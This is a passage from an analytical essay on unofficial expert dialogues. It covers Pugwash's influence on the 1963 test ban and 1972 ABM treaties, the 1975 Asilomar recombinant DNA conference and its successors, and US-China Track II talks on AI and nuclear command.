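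Public fear of fallout, the radioactive dust from tests, is a more convincing explanation for the treaty. Krige points out that the US State Department's own short history links the treaty's origins to growing public attention to fallout. Scientists did much to raise that attention. In Britain, Rotblat spent years disputing official assurances that fallout was harmless, and at early Pugwash meetings scientists from both sides compared what they knew about radiation. The scientists' public arguments may well have done more for the test ban than their private talks.

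### Why anyone would want to ban a defence

The case for Pugwash's influence is stronger for the ABM Treaty, which rests on the counterintuitive idea that a country can make war more likely by protecting itself.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States and the Soviet Union each have 1,000 single-warhead nuclear missiles, and that a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's missiles before launch. The victim would still have 100, enough to ruin the attacker's largest cities, so neither side dares to attack. Now suppose each side puts interceptors around its cities that can stop 100 warheads. If one side strikes first, its interceptors can stop all 100 of the victim's remaining missiles. Against an undamaged force of 1,000, they would stop only one warhead in ten. The interceptors therefore help the side that strikes first far more, which gives a government that expects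 an attack in a crisis a reason to strike first.

The simplest way to restore the old balance is to build more missiles. If a tenth of a country's force would survive an attack, it needs 2,000 missiles to have 200 left, of which 100 would get past the interceptors. In this example, 100 interceptors on one side give the other a reason to build another 1,000 missiles. The first side would then probably want more missiles and more interceptors.

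The ABM Treaty therefore barred both countries from defending their whole territory. It allowed each country one defensive site around its capital and another around a field of long-range missiles, and in 1974 they cut this to one site each. Defending a missile field is less worrying than defending cities, because it helps a country retaliate after an attack rather than escape retaliation for starting one.

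### Evangelista's chain, link by link

Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, made the most detailed case for Pugwash's influence on the treaty in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*. In his account, American scientists concluded that missile defences were dangerous and persuaded influential Soviet colleagues. Those colleagues took the argument to Soviet leaders, who then agreed to limits.

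American scientists worked out the argument at home and brought it to Pugwash, where they made a determined effort to persuade the Soviet delegates. In this, the most celebrated case, the talks spread an idea that one side already had, although organisers often promise that private talks will produce new ones.

Soviet scientists were sceptical at first, and the reasoning was foreign to the Soviet military, which still planned to strike first if it thought an American attack was coming. The best evidence that any of the scientists changed their minds concerns Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who led the Soviet Pugwash group. At a conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, he argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defences. According to British Pugwash, he later recorded that he had privately changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting that year. Two American scientists who met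 him before and after the change thought that informal meetings in between had made him more sympathetic.

Much of the persuading seems to have happened away from the main conferences, which had grown large by 1962, when the London conference had 175 delegates. Scientists who had met through Pugwash set up a smaller Soviet-American study group on disarmament, chaired by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the American physicist Richard Garwin recalls travelling to Moscow with this group, which met at the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The big conferences mattered mainly because they introduced people who could then talk at length in smaller groups.

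Millionshchikov did not oppose missile defences in public until 1969, at a conference in the Soviet resort of Sochi. The delay of about five years fits the argument that privacy lets people voice doubts they could not safely voice in public. But official arms talks opened in Helsinki a month later, so he may have spoken out only once the government no longer minded.

The Pugwash meetings probably made a difference, at least to how soon Soviet scientists changed their minds about missile defence. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere else to discuss such things. Soviet scientists could read American articles on the subject, and some who never went to Pugwash came to oppose missile defence through reading and reflection. But in those articles, Americans usually wrote about why missile defences were bad for the United States. In person, they could explain why missile defences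 were bad for the Soviet Union, answer objections and try again at the next meeting.

There is much less evidence that the scientists persuaded Soviet leaders. A small group around Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev in 1964, made the decisions that led to the treaty. Soviet Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional ties to this group. Leaders also took some interest in the meetings. At a 1967 conference, a senior Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences while a Soviet military official argued against it, and leaders learned of the disagreement. Government officials sat in on a meeting of the study group that December. But hardly any document shows a scientist putting the case to a leader, so historians have to guess how the scientists used their opportunity to influence policy.

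Soviet officials eventually gave the same reasons as the Americans for limiting missile defences, both in public and in private talks. Evangelista takes this as a sign that the scientists' argument had reached the Soviet leadership. But the officials might have repeated the American reasons because they wanted a deal. American officials were also making the argument directly to Soviet officials before and during the negotiations, so the leaders could have learned it without Pugwash.

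The table gives a rough grade to the evidence for each link.

| Link | Best evidence | Main doubt | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet scientists changed their minds | Millionshchikov's own account and two American witnesses | The detailed evidence concerns one man | Strong |
| They would not have done so without the meetings | Few other contacts existed | Some Soviet critics got there by reading | Weak to moderate |
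| They took the argument to leaders | Personal ties and official interest in the meetings | Almost no record of what they told anyone | Weak |
| Leaders would not have agreed to limits otherwise | Soviet officials used the scientists' reasons | Leaders had other reasons to agree | Weak |

### A cheap thing to give up

The main rival explanation is that Soviet leaders had already lost faith in missile defence. Their own projects had gone badly, and by the time of the negotiations their technical advisers may have told them that no system could stop a serious American attack. Brezhnev also wanted almost any arms agreement with the United States, to improve relations. A government in that position could offer to limit missile defences while giving up very little, whether or not anybody had explained why they were dangerous.

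Evangelista disagrees. He thinks there was still much misplaced optimism in Moscow about the technology, and that none of the leaders' other motives was decisive. If he is right about the optimism, the scientists' warning becomes much more important, because leaders who expected a defence to work would hardly have given it up just to get an agreement. The surviving evidence does not show which account is correct, and it is reasonable to consider them about equally likely.

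The rival explanation still leaves a role for Soviet scientists, who were best placed to tell leaders that the interceptors would miss. But they could have learned that from failed tests at home, without meeting any Americans. Both explanations can also be partly true. Leaders already inclined to accept limits may have found it easier once respected scientists told them that limits were wise as well as cheap.

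It helps to put rough numbers on the links in the table. Suppose the chance that private talks changed influential Soviet minds is 90%. If they did, suppose there is a 60% chance that nothing else would have done so in time, then a 70% chance that the scientists pressed the case on leaders, and finally a 50% chance that the leaders would not have agreed without it. The chance that all four are true is

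0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

Each step looks at least as likely as not, but together they imply only about a one-in-five chance that Pugwash was decisive. Other people would choose different numbers, but the final figure will be well below the figure for any single step unless the evidence for all of them is very good. Pugwash is considerably more likely to have helped in some smaller way, for instance by making agreement quicker or easier. Even a one-in-five chance of having been decisive would be a remarkable return for an organisation whose American branch often ran on about $25,000 a year.

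### What historians dispute and why they cannot settle it

Historians largely agree that Pugwash was a useful channel between East and West, but disagree about whether it changed decisions. Karnofsky draws on the historian Paul Rubinson's 2019 literature review, which cites people closely involved in negotiating both the 1963 and the 1972 treaties who directly credited Pugwash. Karnofsky found the case for its influence fairly strong, but noted that he had not examined a detailed study of it.

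Rubinson also suggests that Pugwash may have had most influence on Soviet policy in the 1980s, under Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists, especially his advisers Georgii Arbatov and Yevgeny Velikhov, had been crucial in turning him against nuclear weapons. The evidence for 1972 includes no such statement from a leader about who changed his mind. But Gorbachev may have exaggerated to please Rotblat, and his advisers had many sources of ideas besides the conferences.

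Other scholars are more guarded. Kubbig (1998) examined sources that nobody had evaluated systematically and concluded that the conferences mattered as a forum for communication but had clear limitations. Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, and may also have influenced policy directly.

The Pugwash founders claimed that scientists shared a common language and could set national loyalties aside in discussion. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths. In practice, delegates regularly took their countries' positions, especially during crises. But Kraft and Sachse also consider the myths useful, because they gave people a reason to come and to keep coming when relations were bad.

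The case against missile defences depends on each side keeping enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. Many Japanese scientists in Pugwash wanted to abolish nuclear weapons altogether, and some thought that relying on them to prevent war betrayed the spirit of the 1955 manifesto. The conferences may have helped Soviet and American experts move towards a common view partly by sidelining that objection.

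Rotblat himself wrote some of the standard histories of Pugwash, and other early accounts came from participants or their admirers. Participants naturally remember the conversations that seemed to produce results. Evangelista went further because he gained access to Moscow archives, including those of the Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He found one document particularly valuable, a report on 15 years of Pugwash that Millionshchikov drafted in September 1972. Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued support from the Soviet government, so he had good reason to make the conferences sound useful.

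The way Pugwash worked makes better evidence hard to find. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the privacy of the meetings, the organisation's complicated structure and the lack of an institutional archive among the obstacles. Historians have to rely on Rotblat's papers in Cambridge and on records that national groups left in many countries and languages. Governments still keep many relevant nuclear documents secret. The organising committee's minutes often list only agenda items, because its members did much of their business by letter and telephone, or in private conversations on trains and planes.

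Confidentiality therefore protected the delegates at the time and has protected Pugwash's reputation since. Soviet officials rarely recorded conversations where outsiders could find them, so the lack of a record does not show that a scientist never spoke with Brezhnev, and nobody can disprove a claim that one did. Pugwash left no equivalent of the Federal Reserve's meeting transcripts. Historians would have learned more about Soviet opinion from even a simple list of who argued for what at the 1964 meetings, sealed for 30 years, than from all the published statements.

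### Thirty years of a treaty, and the trouble with famous cases

The ABM Treaty lasted from 1972 until 2002, when the United States withdrew. For most of that period it looked like a durable norm, but it held only as long as both governments wanted it. Pugwash scientists may have persuaded Soviet leaders that missile defences were dangerous, but that belief did not last in Washington, where the argument had started. The 1963 test ban treaty is still in force, although the nuclear powers continued testing underground for decades.

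The ABM Treaty probably did little to slow the arms race directly. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing fast after 1972, and neither country had been about to build a defence against a full-scale attack. The treaty's political effects were more important. Together with limits on offensive missiles agreed at the same time, it formed the two governments' first bilateral arms control deal, and it made later negotiations easier. It would have done so even if Soviet leaders had merely borrowed the scientists' language, because two governments can predict each other more easily when they describe a danger in the same terms.

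People study Pugwash and the ABM Treaty because the case looks like a success, so it is weak evidence of how private talks usually turn out. Pugwash's record is mixed. British Pugwash links the conferences to at least seven treaties, communication during the Cuban missile crisis, and the search for peace in Vietnam. If scholars examined each of those claims as closely as Evangelista examined the ABM Treaty, some would probably turn out to be overstated, as the claim about black boxes does. Pugwash also set out to end the nuclear arms race, but the race continued through the conferences' first three decades.

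Supporters can fairly reply that if a few great successes account for most of the good that unofficial talks do, it makes sense to study the best case closely to see how much is possible. But someone deciding whether to fund another dialogue also needs to know how many dialogues it takes to get one such success, and nobody has counted. The money would be 25 times better spent if the rate were one in 20 rather than one in 500. Studies of many conflicts, such as Böhmelt's, are a better guide to the usual result.

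Pugwash also had advantages that few organisers can arrange. Its Soviet members knew their country's leaders, who were already leaning towards an agreement for their own reasons. Perhaps most importantly, the scientists at first had almost no other way to reach each other. Experts who already read each other's papers and meet at ordinary conferences have less to gain from a new private dialogue than a Soviet physicist did in 1957.

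## Why the Asilomar rules took hold, and what the meeting left out

Pugwash scientists relied on people in power to act on their advice. The biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 had more control because they were proposing rules for their own laboratories. They worked on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. A bacterium that receives this DNA copies it whenever it divides, and may make whatever the new genes encode.

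### From a phone call to federal guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a younger biologist, phoned Berg to warn that the altered bacteria might spread cancer among people. Berg was indignant at first, but after talking to colleagues and friends he postponed the experiment.

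Hardly anyone else could have joined the DNA at the time. Janet Mertz, then a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, recalls in the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025) that the process took six enzymes until she found a way to use only two. After that, she says, a bright high-school student might have managed it. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed an even simpler method. Biologists who heard about it at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg.

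Berg and six other scientists met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Three months later they asked colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, or able to make toxins, when their strain was not already. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. The group also called for an international meeting and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, gives a detailed account of what followed. He directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, so he had a stake in the events he described.

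The Asilomar conference lasted from 24 to 27 February 1975. Three panels presented proposals, and many participants disliked the restrictions on their own type of work. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the call for a pause and now wanted to end it without detailed rules. The organisers stayed up on the last night to write a provisional statement, and participants argued over it all the next morning. When Berg asked who opposed it, four or five people raised their hands, including Cohen, who protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

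The statement's main idea was to match containment to risk. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment uses bacteria and DNA carriers that scientists have weakened so that they should not survive outside the laboratory. The published version set out four levels of risk and a group of experiments that nobody should do yet.

| Estimated risk | Typical precautions |
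|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for steps that make airborne droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure than outside, weakened organisms |
| High | Airlocks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of all waste, thoroughly tested weakened organisms |
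| Too high for now | Postpone the experiment |

The new NIH committee first met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The NIH heard public comments on a fuller draft in February 1976 and issued its guidelines that June. It did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978, after specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. By 2015 the rules put few limits on recombinant DNA research. But laboratories around the world still use biosafety levels that the Asilomar statement influenced, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

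The unofficial meeting therefore led to an agreed text, official adoption, a rule and a lasting norm, which is more than the Oslo talks or any single Pugwash conference achieved.

### How closed the meeting was

Asilomar was by invitation only, and Berg had the final say over the list. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they limited attendance partly to get "the most frank and searching analysis of the potential risks". Hosts of Track II meetings give much the same reason for keeping them small.

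The Asilomar organisers let in the press. They counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media, though Fredrickson's list names only 16 journalists. The journalists agreed not to file stories until the conference ended. The organisers taped the sessions, and any speaker could ask them to switch off the recorder, but nobody did. Journalists could make their own recordings to help them write, but could not broadcast them.

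In the DNA Learning Center's *The media at Asilomar, Sydney Brenner*, Brenner, one of the organisers, recalls that he was the only person who voted to make the press stop recording whenever the official tape stopped. The Watergate scandal had brought down President Nixon six months earlier, and the Americans were afraid of seeming to cover something up.

The organisers meant the official tapes for an archive and wanted to ban copying, but the debate did not stay secret. Michael Rogers of *Rolling Stone* reported who had said what, and Fredrickson drew on the tapes for his history. In 2025 visitors could hear the tapes in the former chapel where the scientists had met (Cobb, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 2025).

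Asilomar is a poor precedent for off-the-record meetings. The organisers restricted who could take part, but newspapers soon reported what participants had said and named them. For off-the-record talks on AI, the conference supports only the argument that a small, selected group of experts may agree on workable rules.

Asilomar suggests that scientists can argue fiercely while being recorded. Watson heckled, with an expletive, that nobody could even measure the risks. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, made members of one panel raise their hands if they had handled germs that cause epidemics, and few had. Some people may still have held back. Cohen and Boyer later gave the writer Henry Bourne the impression that the atmosphere had made scientists afraid to say what they thought or vote accordingly. If so, they were afraid of colleagues in the room, and an off-the-record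 rule would not have protected them, though a secret ballot might have.

The one-day meeting at MIT in April 1974 is a better precedent for private talks. Berg picked the participants and no journalists came. One participant, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts "we'd tell people not to do these experiments". The group then called for a pause, which was probably the boldest step in the whole affair. But it included no expert on plasmids, the loops of bacterial DNA that the pause would affect most, a mistake that a larger group might have avoided. Cohen, who worked on plasmids, found this out the next day and threatened to publish his own letter, so Berg invited him to sign the group's.

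### Why biologists followed the rules

*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for an institute that works on risks from AI, gathers explanations from participants and historians for why the rules took hold. An obvious one is the NIH's money. The agency paid for most of the research and made the guidelines a condition of its grants, so a university scientist who ignored them could lose their laboratory's income. In 1981, for example, the NIH cut funding to Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval.

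Money cannot be the whole explanation. Grace reports that every laboratory observed the 1974 pause, although the NIH did not enforce it, and that companies followed the later guidelines voluntarily. But the pause was less voluntary in some places. In France, according to Fredrickson, the body that reviewed research grants imposed it. The pause also lasted only about seven months, which is much easier to accept than years of restrictions.

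It helped that the field was small enough for most of the leading scientists to know each other, and that several of the most eminent had signed the call for a pause. Publication also made cheating easier to catch. Biologists get credit for a discovery by publishing it in enough detail for others to repeat, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to hide the result or admit to the violation. This check would be much weaker for AI companies, which can sell access to a model without publishing how they made it.

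Commercial interests did not yet dominate at Asilomar. Researchers from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle attended, but nobody had a product to sell. Cobb writes that a few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If the news had come out before the vote, the scientists' attempt to govern themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

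Competition soon tested the rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the gene for insulin used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. But Grace found that companies generally followed the guidelines more strictly than universities did. The companies had more money to spend on safety, and presumably more to lose from lawsuits. Berg thinks people later lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of useful products.

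Grading the rules by risk also helped them take hold. *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream* (Bossu, 2025) quotes Berg's recollection that the debate turned when somebody suggested sorting experiments by risk and applying different precautions to each group. A single rule strict enough for scientists worried about tumour viruses would also have stopped work that almost nobody feared. With several levels of precaution, cautious and impatient scientists could vote for the same document.

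Fear of outside control pushed them the same way. Stevens and Newman, who think scientists should not regulate themselves, report in *Asilomar déjà vu?* (2025) that David Baltimore, another organiser, told an audience at MIT in 1974 that the conference would be a way of "avoiding governmental responses". The organisers also brought in lawyers. One of the four non-scientists at the meeting writes, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), that their job was to make the scientists aware of how severely society would punish them if some "Frankenstein bug" escaped and did harm. On the last evening, the night before the scientists voted, the law professor Roger Dworkin took them through negligence and strict liability, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say on their experiments.

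The most convincing account combines several of these explanations. Graded rules and the fear of something worse got the scientists to agree within four days, and NIH funding then kept most of them to the agreement for years. Both were easier because the field was small. It's harder to say how much difference the conference itself made. Scientists had already asked the NIH for a committee in the 1974 letter, and British and French bodies were working on the problem too, so some rules would probably have appeared anyway. Without Asilomar, they might have come later and varied more from country to country.

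Asilomar also did not demand great self-denial, since the conference ended a pause and most participants wanted to get back to work. Grace notes that Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser, saw colleagues judge their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had concerned his own work. Grace thinks it far from obvious that the scientists would have closed down a large part of their field if the evidence had pointed to a moderate danger without proving it.

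Recombinant DNA research turned out to be fairly safe, so the rules probably prevented no disaster. Their clearest benefit was better laboratory habits. Many newcomers were entering the field without training in microbiology, and some scientists still moved bacterial cultures by sucking them up a glass tube.

### What the organisers set aside

Critics of Asilomar mostly accept that the containment rules were sensible, but object that the meeting covered almost nothing else. According to Stevens and Newman, the MIT historian Charles Weiner complained that it had concentrated "on the means, not the ends". The organisers excluded the genetic engineering of humans and deliberate misuse, both of which scientists had discussed publicly for years.

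Susan Wright, a historian of science, developed this argument in *Molecular Politics* (1994). In her view, scientists turned a political question about who should control a powerful technology, and for what purposes, into a technical one that only they could answer. She found the same narrowing in the smaller expert meetings that prepared the way for looser rules. Those meetings focused on whether laboratory *E. coli* could start an epidemic and paid less attention to other organisms and kinds of harm. Organisers in other fields, including AI, have nevertheless copied the model of scientists governing themselves, which Hurlbut regards as Asilomar's main legacy.

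The omission of weapons looks worse now than it did in 1975. The Biological Weapons Convention was about to come into force, and many people thought it had settled the matter. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A session on weapons might have led other participants to ask how anyone would check that the new methods were not being used for weapons, though it would hardly have exposed those delegates, who had every reason to lie. One panel recommended a treaty against military uses, but the conference did not take this up.

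On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from a group of scientists called Science for the People. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and called for the pause to continue until the public had more of a voice. Participants did not formally discuss the letter. Berg had invited one of the signatories, Jonathan Beckwith, but he did not come.

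The organisers also left out relevant experts. Anderson called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad" because so few had worked with dangerous germs, and Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the statement, regretted the lack of ecologists. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, thought the organisers could have asked health organisations for nominations and invited workplace safety groups. When one panel objected to the final recommendations, the organisers would not publish its view at length alongside them. Krimsky suspected that they feared a visible split would encourage others to take control.

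Defenders reply that the meeting worked because its agenda was narrow. Berg and Baltimore told Grace's institute that the meeting's success depended on keeping to scientific questions. They thought the method would fail for a subject such as stem cell research, where people disagree about values. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, argues in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that it was right to bring the experts together because so few people did this work, but he doesn't think researchers alone should decide such things today. Even Krimsky conceded that a more open process might have lost control of the issues.

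This is a good defence of what happened during those four days, because people who had to agree on laboratory precautions by Thursday lunchtime could not also have settled the ethics of changing human genes. But the defence holds only if someone else takes up the remaining questions, and the organisers did not arrange for that. A presidential commission eventually reported on human genetic engineering in 1982. Its executive director was Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had spoken at Asilomar.

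### The hearings in Cambridge, Massachusetts

The public soon got a chance to discuss safety when Harvard University planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA work in the middle of a crowded city. The laboratory would operate at the second-highest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. Some Harvard scientists objected, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. The city council held a public hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH issued its guidelines (order of events held by MIT Libraries). Scientists argued on both sides in front of residents and television cameras.

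The council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on experiments at the two highest levels, and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The board spent months questioning experts from both sides. In January 1977 it recommended unanimously that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The council turned the recommendation into local law in February.

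The Cambridge board contributed much less to the science than the Asilomar participants had. It began with a complete set of rules and changed them only a little, whereas the biologists had started with almost nothing. But the board applied the rules to everyone in the city, including companies that took no federal money, and gave the rules the consent of people who lived near the laboratories, neither of which the biologists could do. Krimsky sat on the board, which is relevant to his criticism of Asilomar.

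Residents on the board, who had no training in genetics, heard the arguments in public and reached a conclusion close to the experts' own. This supports the experts' rules, since people with no career at stake examined them and largely agreed. It also weakens the claim that only specialists can handle such questions, and with it the experts' case for having kept the public out. The review delayed some of the research by about seven months, roughly as long as the original pause.

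Asilomar gave the scientists less freedom from outside control than they had hoped. Victor McElheny, who covered it for the *New York Times*, says in the DNA Learning Center's *Asilomar as a poor model for the interaction of science and society* that hearings in city councils, state legislatures and Congress showed that self-regulation "wasn't keeping the wolf from the door". Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations. Congress debated several bills but passed none. A more open conference might have calmed some of the later opposition, but people in Cambridge would probably still have wanted a say about a laboratory in their city.

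### Two later meetings

On 10 May 2016 almost 150 people met at Harvard Medical School to discuss building a complete human genome from chemicals. The organisers told them not to contact journalists or post about the meeting on Twitter. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, had turned down an invitation. He and Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist then at Northwestern University, published an essay the same day arguing that nobody should plan such a project without first openly discussing whether it was right. They asked, for example, whether it would be acceptable to make a copy of Einstein's genome, and who would decide.

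George Church, the Harvard geneticist who helped organise the meeting, said it was meant to be open. He said the organisers closed it because a journal was still considering their paper about the project and did not want the contents released early. *Science* published the paper about three weeks later. The secrecy was therefore not meant to encourage frank speech, and it harmed the project, since much of the press coverage was about it. In 2018 the organisers chose a more modest first goal, making cells that resist viruses.

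Endy later helped organise the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. It drew about 300 people from 25 countries, according to Making Science Public. They included social scientists, artists, Indigenous representatives and critics of the industry, and about a fifth were early in their careers. Reporters from *Nature*, the *New York Times* and other publications attended.

The 2025 meeting was more varied than the one in 1975, but it was closed to the public. Stevens and Newman report that the organisers encouraged journalists to publish nothing until the end, much as in 1975, but went further by allowing any working discussion to be declared off the record. They also report that the organisers turned away at least one scientist critical of the field. The Canadian campaign network CBAN and other groups called the meeting a "closed-door event of screened participants". GMWatch's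 *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports that a wider civil society statement challenged the democratic legitimacy of anything the meeting might propose.

Inviting varied people did not guarantee a varied discussion. In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, Kosmehl (2025) describes attending as one of 50 "Next Generation Leaders". She works for a group that campaigns on genetically modified crops and expected to hear about safety. She found that most participants worked in biotechnology and worried more about the public's lack of trust in them than about safety. Cobb, who also took part, was more positive about the younger scientists, who raised questions of fairness and access.

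The organisers had put biological weapons on the programme this time, and participants published a condemnation of them. But Cobb noticed no debate about altering human embryos and little about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had explicitly raised the latter. Participants can evidently miss important questions even when nobody keeps them off the agenda.

The participants produced no joint statement, but over the next three months they wrote and endorsed the 27 appeals described earlier, some of which are quite specific. One group wanted to limit access to biological data for training AI models, with tiers of restriction modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Its members had a recent example of why voluntary restraint may fail. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model that can design genetic sequences, had left out data on viruses that infect people. Within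 a month of the model's publication, a user had put such data back and posted the altered model online.

The 1975 conference got a much firmer result than the 2025 meeting, and from a narrower group, but this is weak evidence that openness gets in the way of agreement. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* warns that there have been too few meetings of this kind to judge how well they work, and the Cambridge hearings, the most open of these events, ended in a law. In Cambridge and at the first Asilomar, participants faced one fairly narrow question, scientists needed an answer before they could resume work, and a public body was ready to put the answer into force. The 2025 participants had five broad themes, no paused experiments and no agency waiting to adopt what they wrote.

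## Have US-China expert talks on AI led to official agreements?

American and Chinese AI experts have an advantage that the 2025 Asilomar participants lacked, because their governments have sometimes been looking for things to agree on. Since 2023 the two governments have held a few official talks on AI and reached several short understandings. Unofficial groups had usually discussed the same subjects first. The best evidence that these discussions contributed concerns military contacts in general, and the evidence is thinner for the agreements on AI itself.

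| Date | Place | Official step |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | California | Biden and Xi agree to start official talks on AI and to restore military dialogue |
| May 2024 | Geneva | Officials hold the first AI talks and issue no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Lima | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to start new official talks on AI |
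| September 2026 | New York and Washington | Officials discuss AI during trade talks, and the leaders agree on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agree, by the American account, that humans must be involved in major military actions |

### Who takes part and what they publish

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) was in its seventh year in 2026. Its members are specialists in technology and national security, and some of the Americans are former officials. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, an essay published shortly before the official talks of May 2024, says that they meet in neutral countries and that the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the work. The group has published more than most such dialogues. At its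 ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, it discussed the first six entries of a public glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". The two teams compared definitions their governments had already published rather than trying to write shared ones. An official preparing for talks could use that comparison without knowing about the meeting.

A second group deals with military AI. Its American members include Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, and another former senior official who spoke anonymously to the defence news site DefenseScoop. According to the site's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, the group took up AI in about 2018. The Chinese members at first preferred to discuss broad principles, so the Americans proposed role-playing exercises. In one, an imaginary country's weapon killed another country's pilot because its algorithm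 malfunctioned. The players realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible could prove it had built and tested the weapon carefully.

The former official said the exercises convinced the Chinese that they had to get into detail. The group then worked on definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. Much of what outsiders know about the group comes from interviews with the two Americans, which DefenseScoop agreed not to publish until the meeting in Thailand was over.

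AI companies have also taken part in private talks. In January 2024 the *Financial Times*, citing people who were there, reported that experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese specialists in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions.

Other such channels include the digital economy series that met in Beijing in October 2025 and an economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that covers AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel. Some of those may involve Europeans but no Americans.

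### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls it the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed this. The statement covers only the decision itself, not the use of AI in systems that warn of an attack or pass on orders. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still be complying with it.

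Shanahan told NPR that this statement was possible only because of years of Track II work "on this very topic". Earlier accounts support his claim that the unofficial talks dealt with the subject before the statement. Six months before the leaders met in Lima, he told DefenseScoop that nuclear command and control was a reason for holding such talks. The Brookings essay from the same spring reports that its American and Chinese teams had already agreed that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

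The leaders' sentence closely resembles the one in the essay, but this is weaker evidence of influence because there are only a few ways to say that people, not machines, should decide on nuclear war. American policy also contained the idea before the essay did. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

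The American policy covers both the decision and the steps that inform it, while the experts' text and the leaders' statement cover only the decision. The experts may have influenced the statement's narrower scope, but it is equally possible that officials sought the broader American version and China refused.

American officials did not need Track II to give them the idea, but they did need a Chinese leader willing to endorse it publicly. The case for Shanahan's claim depends on whether unofficial talks helped with that. They may have, since Chinese experts who had discussed the question for years could have told their government that the Americans were serious and that China would give up little by making the commitment. But no Chinese official has said publicly that this happened, and the essay does not show whether the Tsinghua team changed its mind or held the same view from the start.

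MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) offer a rival account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They argue that each government already favored human control for its own reasons, and that the two sides negotiated only "the timing and context of the announcement". If so, nobody had to persuade either government, though experts may still have reassured each one that the other would agree.

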